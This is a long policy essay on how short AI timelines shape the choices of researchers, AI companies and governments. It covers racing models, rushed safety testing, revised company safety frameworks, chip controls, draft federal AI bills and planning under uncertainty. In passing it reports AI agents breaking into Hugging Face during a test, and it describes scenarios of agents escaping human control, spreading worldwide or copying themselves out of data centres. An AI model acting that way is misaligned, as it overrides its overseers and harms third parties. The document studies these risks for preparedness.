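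If a forecaster has an incentive to make a particular forecast, listeners should trust it less, but the incentive doesn't make the opposite forecast true. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years. She consults an expert who says "soon" 90 per cent of the time when AI arrives within five years and 20 per cent of the time when it doesn't. If he says "soon", her estimate should rise to 66 per cent. If he has a project to sell, and would say "soon" 60 per cent of the time when AI doesn't arrive within five years, her estimate should rise only to 39 per cent.

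Events since then have supported the people accused of exaggerating. One participant who had been sceptical in 2019 wrote six years later that the enthusiasts, whatever their motives, had been right that people were underrating AI. But someone who believes a true forecast for bad reasons may still make poor decisions based on it.

### Who comes to hold short timelines

Researchers can also prefer urgent work before they come to believe that AI is near. Suppose 100 researchers like fast projects, 100 like slow ones, and all of them choose projects by that preference alone. If 70 of the first group and 30 of the second come to believe in short timelines, 70 per cent of the believers will be doing fast projects, compared with 30 per cent of everyone else. A survey would show a gap of 40 percentage points even though the belief had changed nobody's choice.

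Selection effects could affect most of the evidence about the field. People who think AGI is far away are less likely to make a career of AI safety, as a reader of the February survey pointed out, and those who worry mainly about present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and wouldn't attend a summit on existential risk. In that survey, which was taken at such a summit, the middle half of answers for the year by which AGI is 50 per cent likely ran from 2031 to 2036. In a much larger 2023 survey of published AI researchers, the middle half of answers about full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The definitions differ and the 2023 survey is older, but the gap is very large. Another reader thought the organisers had chosen guests partly for their views, and guessed that the guests represented about 30 per cent of thinking about AI safety. An organiser accepted that the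 group was selected, but doubted that the summit's reading material had swayed the answers as much as the critic implied.

Hiring can also favor people who already have short timelines. When Coefficient Giving advertised for a chief of staff for its short-timelines team, it asked for "a higher level of context on AI futurism" than a similar job on another team required. The requirement makes sense for the work, but people who have read a great deal about AI futures probably had short timelines before they applied.

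The people who leave are harder to count. Someone who worked 60-hour weeks because she expected AGI by 2025, and burned out in 2024, would probably not have been at a 2026 summit of safety leaders to fill in the survey.

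## How have short timelines changed the choices of AI companies and governments?

A safety researcher who expects transformative AI by 2028 can change only her own work, but a company or government with the same forecast can also change when it arrives, by speeding up AI development, stopping it or regulating it. People with short timelines have argued for all three.

### Opposite policies from the same forecast

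In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected automated researchers to then make years of further progress very quickly. He concluded that the United States had to stay ahead of China, protect its AI companies from spies and eventually bring AGI development into a government project. He also argued that a comfortable lead would help safety by letting the leading country slow down when the work became most dangerous.

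In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, were among the signatories. The statement noted that leading companies aimed to build superintelligence in the coming decade, so people who expected it as late as 2034 could also sign.

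Others want rules soon. Congressman Don Beyer, a sponsor of one of the bills now before Congress, says that Congress must act swiftly and also "get it right" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Each policy needs premises that a forecast can't supply:

| Policy | What its supporters also have to believe |
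|---|---|
| Racing | A rival is close behind and won't stop, its victory would be very bad, and the leader would really use its lead for safety |
| A ban | Other countries would join, and inspectors could catch anyone who cheated |
| Rapid regulation | Officials can write workable rules before AI arrives, tests can reveal the danger, and companies will comply |

Suppose an official thinks that racing gives a 60 per cent chance of a good outcome, while a pause gives a 90 per cent chance if China joins and 30 per cent if it doesn't. If China is equally likely to join or not, a pause also gives a 60 per cent chance, so pausing is better only if China is more likely than not to join. Two officials who accept these figures and both expect superintelligence in 2028 will choose opposite policies if one puts the probability that China joins at 30 per cent and the other at 70.

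The date has some effect on *q*. Less time makes inspections harder to negotiate, but both governments may be more willing to try if they think the danger is near.

### A race without a clock

The best-known formal argument about racing is a model in *Racing to the Precipice*, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman circulated as a technical report in 2013 and published in a journal in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

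A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If two companies with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1 don't know how capable they are and both choose total safety, each wins half the time and its AI always works, so each expects 0.5. If one cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 per cent but its AI works only nine times in ten, so it expects 0.595 × 0.9 = 0.54. If the other does the same to keep up, each wins half the time again but expects only 0.45, down from 0.5. Either company would be worse off returning to total safety alone, because it would then win only 40.5 per cent of the time.

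Both companies keep cutting safety until it reaches 0.5, where each has an expected payoff of 0.25. If one then cut to 0.4, its chance of winning would rise to 0.595, but its expected payoff would fall to 0.595 × 0.4 = 0.24, so neither has a reason to go lower. The chance of disaster is 50 per cent, although both companies would have preferred full safety from everyone.

In general, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, or total safety if that figure is above 1. Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens when teams know more. With *µ* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

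| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model, the race is safer when there is less enmity between teams and, in these cases, when there are fewer teams. It is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and so does a leader that can see a rival just behind. This doesn't count against publishing timeline forecasts, since the information in the model is about who is ahead, and a company can't learn that from a forecast that AI will arrive in 2028. METR's assessment of the pace at Anthropic comes closer to that kind of information, since rivals could use it to judge how far behind they are.

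The model doesn't account for when AI arrives, so the chance of disaster in the worked case is 50 per cent whether the race ends in 2028 or 2045. Concluding that short timelines are more dangerous requires another assumption, and the most natural one is that safety work takes time. Suppose it takes four years of work to make the system safe, and AI arrives in two. If half the time gives half the protection, the two companies' chance of success falls from 50 to 25 per cent, and the chance of disaster rises to 75 per cent.

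One could also assume that rivals are closer together in a short race. If skipping every precaution saves six months, and capabilities vary by a year's worth of progress, *µ* is 2 and both companies take every precaution. If capabilities vary by only six months' worth, *µ* is 1 and the companies again face a 50 per cent chance of disaster.

But other assumptions make an early finish safer. If only two companies can reach the goal by 2028 but five can by 2035, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent for the early race and 80 per cent for the late one. Armstrong and colleagues' only remark about duration also supports this view. They observe that if a race takes some time, teams will reduce their precautions gradually until they reach equilibrium. If the two companies in the example each started at a safety level of 1 and cut it by 0.05 a year, they would be at 0.9 if the race ended after two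 years and at 0.5 if it ended after ten.

### Testing in days

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside testers just days to test new models for safety, whereas testers had about six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. Some had less than a week before the planned launch of the reasoning model o3. METR, one of the outside groups, said publicly that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time.

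OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That answer is fair for tests that a computer can run overnight, but less convincing for dangers that people find by exploring. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Testers who get a week can't make up for the lost time just by working harder, because they have to see what a model does before they know what to try next.

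The people who spoke to the *Financial Times* blamed competition, and OpenAI was trying to keep ahead of Google, Meta and others. But OpenAI's leaders had also been saying for some time that AGI was near, and that belief could have had the same effect. Comparing OpenAI with a company that faced the same competition but expected AGI later helps to tell the two causes apart.

In March 2025 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, was saying that AGI was probably five to ten years away, later than Anthropic's leaders expected. That month Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, but didn't publish a safety report on it until about three weeks later. Google described the release as experimental. The delay suggests that a company can hurry a release even if its leaders don't expect AGI very soon, though it doesn't show that Google rushed the testing itself.

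### Why companies changed their safety frameworks

The largest AI companies have written safety frameworks that state what protections they will have in place before they train or release models with dangerous capabilities. Several have since changed these promises, and their explanations give more direct evidence about their motives.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the situation had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had written in its own framework that one company's protections would do society much less good if others didn't adopt similar ones. Both arguments are about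 rivals, so a company could make them whether it expected AGI in 2027 or 2045.

OpenAI did cite pace when explaining another change, saying that it needed automated tests that could keep up with more frequent improvements to its models.

Anthropic made a larger change to its safety policy in February 2026. The earlier version had committed the company to stop training more capable models if it couldn't put adequate protections in place first. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company gave several reasons, including that governments had done little, that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model was dangerous, and that no company could meet some of the strictest requirements by itself. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that with AI advancing so fast, it made little sense for the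 company to bind itself while competitors went ahead.

Kaplan's explanation combines fast AI progress with competition, and each is a weaker reason without the other. If Anthropic had no competitors, fast progress would be a reason to keep the promise, because the danger would be closer. If AI were decades away, Anthropic could stop for three months and catch up with its competitors later. Short timelines increase competitive pressure by making a pause look like permanent defeat. So believing timelines are short may worsen safety decisions mainly in companies that are already racing.

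The timing is some further evidence that short timelines were not the main cause. Anthropic changed its policy after outside forecasts had lengthened in 2025 and before they shortened again in April 2026, so we might have expected any pressure from short timelines to have eased by February 2026. But Anthropic's leaders had their own forecasts and could see their own models. According to Ord's essay for Forethought, Dario Amodei had said in early 2025 that AI comparable to a country of geniuses would almost certainly exist by 2030.

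Anthropic's lobbying is also hard to explain by its forecast alone. In October 2026, *Politico* published a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim argues that the draft was much weaker than a rival bill in Congress and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. He thinks Anthropic's business interests had won out over its concerns about safety. This is one critic's reading of a draft. But if he is right, Anthropic's belief in short timelines did not decide the draft's contents, since a company that expects dangerous AI soon would seem to have more reason than most to want strong rules quickly.

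### What officials made of AI 2027

Officials have responded to the AI Futures Project's scenario in ways that mostly fit what they already wanted. Vice President Vance, who had read it, told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he worried about the kinds of things it describes. When the interviewer asked whether the government might pause AI if it became dangerous enough, Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and Americans could end up at the mercy of Chinese AI. The argument for racing depends on the same assumption, that a rival would not stop.

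In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that the "doomer" stories of a rapid take-off had been wrong, because several companies' models were improving at the same time and none had pulled far ahead. When Kokotajlo lengthened his forecast that autumn, another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, suggested that the AI 2027 project should change its name if its authors now expected 2030. Ord expected forecasters who named a year to lose credibility in this way.

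President Trump talks as though superintelligence has arrived but does not appear to feel any need to prepare for it. In September 2026 he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Two weeks later he signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*). The same day, the administration announced a voluntary safety agreement with AI companies, and Vance said it preferred working with the companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

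The administration's views had nevertheless begun to change in the spring because of Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability that Anthropic announced in April. Forecasts had little to do with the change. The model found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30 day government access*. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the White House had spent the months before the announcement dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI, and had mostly engaged with the issue by trying to override state safety laws.

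By May Trump was ready to sign an order that would have given officials up to 90 days to review powerful new models before release. eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* reports that Sacks, who had left his post by then, warned him that the order would slow innovation, and that Trump withdrew it hours before the signing. He signed a new version in June. CIO Dive reports that the only major difference was the review period, cut to 30 days after technology executives and some of Trump's advisers called 90 too long.

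The argument about the 90-day review depends on how close foreign rivals are. If every leading American company has to wait equally long, the review doesn't change which of them is ahead, but it could let a foreign rival overtake them. A 90-day wait would matter a great deal if China were two months behind, but very little if it were two years behind.

### Chip controls for 2028 and for 2035

Limits on selling advanced chips to China are probably the clearest case of a government policy that looks better on short timelines than on long ones. The United States introduced sweeping controls in October 2022. If transformative AI arrives while China still can't make enough chips of its own, the controls may keep it behind. But they also give Chinese companies a reason to build their own chip industry, and if transformative AI arrives in 2035, those companies will have had 13 years to do it.

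Ord thinks the controls may well have backfired by then. He told Forethought readers that the White House considered this risk when it drafted the controls, but was focused on shorter timelines.

Suppose the controls are worth 10 units if AI arrives by 2030 and do 6 units of harm if it arrives later. If *p* is the chance that it arrives by 2030, the controls are worth having when 10*p* is more than 6(1 − *p*), which is when *p* is above 37.5 per cent. An official who accepts the November forecast from Lifland and colleagues should support them. An official who agrees with Ord that AI has a one in five chance of arriving within five years should oppose them, or look for a version that does less to encourage Chinese chipmakers.

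The benefit also depends on whether the controls work. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that reached China through a company called Megaspeed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Huang said he hadn't known. If leaks like this halved the controls' benefit without weakening China's reason to make its own chips, the chance of arrival by 2030 would have to be above 55 per cent.

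The harm is uncertain as well. China's government had made self-sufficiency in chips a goal years before the controls, so it might have built much of the same industry anyway. An American government could relax the controls if forecasts lengthened, but China would still have the factories it had already built.

### Eighteen months to start

Hashim and colleagues describe three serious bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, that were before Congress in early December 2026. The bills, none of which is law, would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

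| Bill | How it would control dangerous models |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations check models, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations check models, and a company needs approval before releasing an advanced one |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside the companies, and models must meet government safety standards |

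The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of these, and the only one with sponsors from both parties. It would also let officials limit how fast a company's models improve and require a minimum of human oversight. Hashim thinks this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. Such a power makes sense mainly to someone who thinks AI may soon improve itself rapidly.

Yet most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the law on the last day of 2026, they would start at the end of June 2028. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of TED-AI arriving before the start of 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent, if nobody slows development. On their forecast, a law written partly to control the automation of AI research could easily start after that automation was complete. Spreading Ord's 20 per cent chance of transformative AI evenly over five years gives only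 a 6 per cent chance that it arrives within the 18 months.

Congress could shorten the wait, but officials need some of that time to write standards and hire evaluators. Suppose careful rules take 18 months and hurried rules take six. If they start before AI arrives, the careful rules would do 10 units of good and the hurried rules would do 6. This example assumes for simplicity that rules do nothing if they start after AI arrives, which is too pessimistic.

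| Forecast | Chance of arrival within 6 months | Chance of arrival within 18 months | Value of hurried rules | Value of careful rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's, spread evenly | 2% | 6% | 5.9 | 9.4 |
| A very short one | 15% | 60% | 5.1 | 4.0 |

How quickly lawmakers should act therefore depends on when they expect advanced AI to arrive, so those who want the same rules may still disagree about how long to wait before adopting them.

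The draft partly avoids this choice by starting its measures at different times. The commerce secretary would be able to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, in case advanced AI arrives early. But the secretary can stop a dangerous model only if someone has noticed that it is dangerous. If the evaluators start work later, the secretary would at first have to rely on reports from companies and outside testers.

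The 18 months also haven't begun, because the bill is still a draft. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January lapses and has to be introduced again. If a new Congress passed it at the end of 2027, most of the measures would start in mid-2029. For a planner with short timelines, persuading Congress to vote six months earlier would help as much as cutting six months from the wait, and officials would still have the full 18 months to prepare.

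Voluntary agreements can move much faster. On 3 December, the chairs of the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of September's accord. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and control standards and board reviews have deadlines in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The accord is nonbinding (*Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, Political Wire, 2026), so a company would not break the law by missing a deadline. Four weeks is also little time to choose an auditor, and a company could meet the deadline by hiring one that will ask few questions.

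### Whether incidents move policy more than forecasts

In July 2026, during a test, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The response gives some idea of how an actual incident affects decisions compared with a prediction.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos |
| June | Trump signs the order on reviewing models before release |
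| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face; members of the House introduce a bill to let the government shut down dangerous models, and the FRONTIER Act |
| Early September | Members of the House propose the Stop Rogue AI Act; current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warn publicly that AI could threaten human existence |
| Late September | The White House announces its accord with the companies; a Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on rogue AI |
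| October | The administration's AI task force starts work |
| November and December | Members of Congress publish the SAFE AI Act outline and draft, and introduce the MONITOR Act |

After the breach of an AI startup, lawmakers from both parties demanded information from OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that the recent incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage that agents could do. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) says that the task force told companies to report incidents when it began its work. Nothing like this followed the publication of AI 2027 in April 2025. In their announcement, the three sponsors of the SAFE AI Act mention incidents, expert warnings and the need to act quickly,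 but none of them gives a date by which they expect AGI.

An incident may persuade people who aren't convinced by a forecast, because they can believe it happened without judging a model of the future. It also gives them somebody to hold responsible. Hawley argued at the Senate hearing that developers should pay for damage their AI causes (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

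Still, much of what Congress is considering predates the break-in. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the FRONTIER Act grew out of a discussion draft that was seven weeks old when members introduced the bill on 23 July. Hawley and Blumenthal had already introduced a bill in the autumn of 2025 that would create a federal programme to assess AI systems. People who worried early about advanced AI had written the proposals that others took up after the incident, much as British researchers had kept trial designs ready for the next pandemic.

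Warnings also contributed to lawmakers' response. On 3 September, Sabin (2026) wrote in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* that Washington had been slow to respond to the break-in. Solender describes several new bipartisan efforts in the week after the employees spoke out. According to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026), Hawley cited recent warnings about existential risk in his inquiry into OpenAI. The order of events suggests that the incident made the warnings easier to believe, and that the warnings persuaded lawmakers to treat the incident as more than an ordinary hack. But there was only one incident and one set of warnings, both in the same summer, so nobody can say how much effect either would have had alone.

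There was also no agreement after the incident about what to do. At the hearing, senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would let China take the lead, and people who agree about timelines disagree about this too. In the first week of September, American officials were urging other G20 countries to take a hands-off approach to regulating AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson indicated that the House would not act before its six-week recess. Five months after the break-in, Congress had passed none of the bills.

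Rules written after an incident can also be too narrow. The Stop Rogue AI Act would give the government's standards agency a year to write guidance, voluntary for most organisations, on keeping inventories of AI agents and tamper-proof logs of their actions. Such guidance might well prevent another break-in, but it would do little about a company that automates its own research, where no incident has yet shown lawmakers what can go wrong. The limits on the pace of progress in the draft SAFE AI Act address a danger known mainly from forecasts and evidence such as METR's.

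### Slow institutions

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that policy should depend this much on when AI reaches particular capabilities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, they call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. A hospital that could use AI to plan treatment still has to change its procedures, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

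If Kapoor and his co-authors are right, a labour ministry may have years to prepare after AI becomes able to do most jobs. An official who treats the arrival of TED-AI as the deadline for all policy would rush some work unnecessarily. Kapoor and his co-authors want governments to reform institutions, and they call society's ability to withstand shocks the most neglected defence against AI risks. A country can begin that work without agreeing on when TED-AI will arrive.

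Their argument is weaker for harms that don't depend on anyone adopting AI. OpenAI's agents were able to break into Hugging Face without the company first changing its procedures. METR's assessment of Anthropic also suggests that AI companies adopt their own tools unusually quickly. A government therefore needs an early deadline for security and automated research, and a later one for most changes to people's jobs.

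Slow institutions give workers time to adjust, but they also delay protection. The 18-month wait in the SAFE AI Act draft is an example of organisations changing more slowly than technology. If an AI company can double its rate of progress while a legislature is still holding hearings, regulators will have less time to respond.

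## How can someone act on a short forecast without deciding badly?

Someone who expects AI soon has a reason to act before she is sure what to do. How long she should keep checking her plan depends on how much more checking would improve her decision and on the chance that AI arrives before she finishes.

Suppose an AI company's head of security has designed a measure to stop AI agents from copying themselves out of its data centres. She thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the design is right. If her team spends three months checking and fixing it, the chance will rise to 90 per cent. The measure is worth 1 if it is right and in place when AI arrives, and otherwise 0. Let *p* be the chance that AI arrives within three months. Adopting the measure now is worth 0.7, and checking it first is worth 0.9(1 − *p*). Checking first is better if 0.9(1 − *p*) is more than 0.7, which is true when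 *p* is below 2/9, or about 22 per cent.

As with the fast and slow projects, her median matters only for what it implies about *p*. The simplest assumption is a constant arrival rate. Under that assumption, if her median is *m* months away, the chance that AI has not arrived halves every *m* months, so *p* = 1 − 2^(−3/*m*).

| Median | Chance of arrival within three months | Value of adopting now | Value of checking first |
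|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | 4% | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| One year | 16% | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Six months | 29% | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The two options are equally good when 2^(−3/*m*) = 7/9, which gives a median of 8.3 months. So she should check first unless her median is less than about eight months away. By the same algebra, a check that brings this gain in accuracy is worth making if it takes less than about 36 per cent of the time to the median. That is four months for someone with a one-year median and 17 months for someone with a four-year median.

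Even very short forecasts rarely pass this point. The top of the range from Lifland and colleagues is a 65 per cent chance of TED-AI before 2028, if nobody slows development. If the monthly risk is constant over the 13 months that remain, the chance in the next three is just under 22 per cent, so the two options are almost equal. But they expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to come first, so the chance for the next three months should be lower.

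### Changing the assumptions

The case for acting now, or for stopping after the first review, is stronger when an organisation requires several reviews in a row. If it takes four three-month reviews to raise the chance of being right from 70 to 90 per cent, checking first is better than acting now only if the forecast's median is more than about 33 months away. Later reviews also tend to find less. A second review that raised the chance from 90 to 95 per cent would be worth the wait only if the median were more than three years away.

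This doesn't hold if each check covers a different part of a plan and every part has to work. If each of four unchecked parts has a 70 per cent chance of working, all four work 24 per cent of the time. Checking all four raises that to 66 per cent. Checking them one after another takes a year, but is still worthwhile if the median forecast is above about eight months. If four teams check the parts simultaneously, that threshold falls to just over two months.

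A hurried check may also help much less than a calm one. In the clinical experiment, people who felt very rushed gained only about a third as much from searching for evidence as those who felt little or no rush. If urgency cut the security team's gain from 20 points to five, checking would be worthwhile only with a median timeline of at least two and a half years.

The case for checking is stronger if a wrong measure does harm. Suppose staff trust the new measure and drop an older safeguard, so that a wrong design does as much harm as a right one does good. Adopting it now is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and checking first is worth 0.8(1 − *p*). Checking is better whenever *p* is below 50 per cent, which means a median above three months. Salamon's principle that people should ask how well they know what to do in an emergency also favours checking. In the original example, if the first design had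 only a 50 per cent chance of being right, checking would be better for any *p* below 44 per cent.

The case for acting now is stronger if the team can correct the measure later. The team can adopt the design today, check it while it is in use, and fix it after three months. This plan is worth 0.7 if AI arrives during the check and 0.9 if it arrives later, or 0.9 − 0.2*p* on average. It beats both original options for any forecast, with a value of 0.89 for a four-year median and 0.84 for a six-month one.

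But people have to go back and make the correction. If *r* is the chance that they do, the value is 0.7 + 0.2*r*(1 − *p*). With a four-year median, this is better than checking first only if *r* is above about 85 per cent. With a one-year median, 34 per cent is enough. So a team that expects AI within a year can accept a fair chance of never revisiting its decision, but a team with a four-year median should check first or make very sure it revisits the decision.

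### Separating the forecast from the plan

A planner can avoid some mistakes by writing her forecast and her plan on separate pages. In the forecast, she names the milestone and gives a probability for each of several dates. In the plan, she gives her choice, her reasons and the probability at which she would choose differently. In the example that probability is 22 per cent. Two colleagues who put *p* at 4 and 16 per cent are both below 22, so both should check first and they can stop arguing about the date.

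The forecast page should also be written calmly, because in the route-planning experiment, messages telling people to hurry made them more stressed and cut their planning time. That experiment didn't involve forecasts or long decisions, so it gives only indirect support for separate pages. The swine flu programme shows the problem more directly, because a letter arguing for a particular plan turned a small chance of a pandemic into a prediction of one.

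A rule can also leave out the date. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes Karnofsky's proposal for "if-then commitments", in which a company promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability. People who expect that ability in 2027 and people who expect it in 2040 can agree on such a rule, though they may still disagree about how much to spend on the protections now.

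### Testing a plan against several dates

A planner can ask how her plan would turn out if AI arrived in 2027, 2031 or 2040, and look for steps that help in all three cases. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) develops a version of this approach for governments. It criticizes the usual practice of ranking threats by likelihood and preparing for the highest-ranked ones. For example, an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a virus that spread from people without symptoms, as Covid-19 did.

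Mengesha and colleagues collected 28 scenarios involving loss of control over AI, extreme concentration of power, biological weapons and cyberattacks. They chose scenarios that differed as much as possible, without estimating how likely each was. They asked what a government would need to be able to do in each one, such as cutting off a model's computing power. A "no-regret" ability helps in many scenarios without causing serious harm of its own.

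In a pilot, getting institutions to act and working with other countries ranked at or near the top under most rules a government might use to set priorities. If that result holds up, officials could start on both without first agreeing on a forecast or on how much risk to accept. The exception was a rule that counted only abilities powerful enough to stop a crisis. Under that rule, getting institutions to act qualified in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing models already in use ranked first, qualifying in 32 per cent.

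The pilot covered only 13 of 65 abilities, and at most two people rated each one. It tested whether a small team could use the method, not whether governments make better decisions with it. The range of scenarios may also be narrower than it looks. In the summer of 2026, Britain's Government Office for Science published five possible AI futures for officials to test policies against (Aldane, 2026, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*). Every scenario in the pilot fits at least two of these futures, but most fit "Take-off" better than "Slow Burn". A government that relied on the pilot's scenarios would still be preparing mainly for fast progress.

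### Reversible steps and review dates

A planner can take correctable measures at once, so she should sort the steps of her plan by how easily she could undo them. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out four stages for judging whether the damage from an AI incident is reversible: containing it, regaining control, restoring the technical systems, and restoring society to its earlier state. A planner can apply the same stages to her own choices. A company that publishes a model's weights fails at the first stage because it can't recall the copies. A company that delays a release by a month can usually reverse the decision the next day, though it can't recover the time already lost.

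One plan often contains both kinds of step. A government that wants to inspect data centres can hire and train inspectors now, and decide later whether to give them the power to shut a centre down. The pandemic cases support dividing decisions this way, though they can't show how much it helps.

A review date raises *r* in the calculation above, the chance that the planner will return to the decision. The date alone is not enough. In the swine flu programme, officials held reviews but had not said what finding would make them stop. A researcher who drops a slow project because of a short forecast could write down the probability at which she would resume it and the day she will check. This would also keep her from reconsidering every time a prominent forecaster changes his mind. She might name one thing that would bring the review forward, such as a new measurement of the pace inside an AI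 company.

### Imagining failure and asking an outsider

Before a team commits to a plan, each member can imagine that it is 2029 and the plan has failed, then write down why. This exercise, called a premortem, gives people permission to criticise a plan they are about to carry out. They should write before anyone speaks, because groups make worse use of what their members know after the members hear one another's first preferences.

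In Bowman's experiment with the two drugs, underlining the facts that only one member knew raised the share of groups choosing the better drug by 20 percentage points when the groups were hurried and 26 when they weren't. This suggests how much a team could gain by bringing out such facts. The groups didn't imagine a failure, so the figures apply to only part of what a premortem is meant to do.

The same experiment gives a reason to ask for a review from someone with a different forecast, who has probably read different papers and talked to different people. The reviewer doesn't have to persuade the team that her forecast is right. The team can ask her separately whether the plan makes sense if the team's forecast is right, and what the team would lose if hers is. An economist who expects AI in 2045 might accept that a security project is urgent if AI is near, and also notice that the team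 has cancelled a training programme it would badly miss if AI is late.

The reviewer should give her opinion in writing before she hears what the head of the organisation thinks. In the Navy experiment, people under stress were more likely to give up their own answers, whatever their rank. A reviewer who becomes as alarmed as the team may do the same. If the review takes three months, it has to pass the same test as any other check.

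### Plans written before the emergency

Some AI emergencies may leave officials only hours to act. They can still deliberate for months, provided they do it beforehand.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the American government would detect and respond to three threats: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign power stealing a model's weights, and users bypassing a model's safeguards to make biological weapons. In the first scenario, a company uses its own AI to speed up its research tenfold. Some employees worry about national security but don't know whom in government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

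Wasil and colleagues recommended a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise such an emergency, auditors inside AI companies, written plans with triggers for using them, regular drills, and a clear division of responsibility between agencies. They argued that a threat only has to be plausible to justify this preparation. Most of these measures cost little compared with the harm they might prevent, so even an official with a fairly long forecast could support them. The scenario has also become less remote. In it, the previous generation of AI had sped up research two to three times, which is not far from METR's November estimate for Anthropic.

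RAND, an American research organisation, simulated a similar emergency with people who might have to manage one. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that began in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former American officials and the rest were analysts. They played the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the first round, nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, they learned that AI agents had acted without human control and were spreading around the world.

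The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for further Chinese action, perhaps around Taiwan. If the agents were acting alone, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They thought it would be very hard to do both, so a wrong guess in the first week could ruin the response in the second. But they found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, including protecting critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots.

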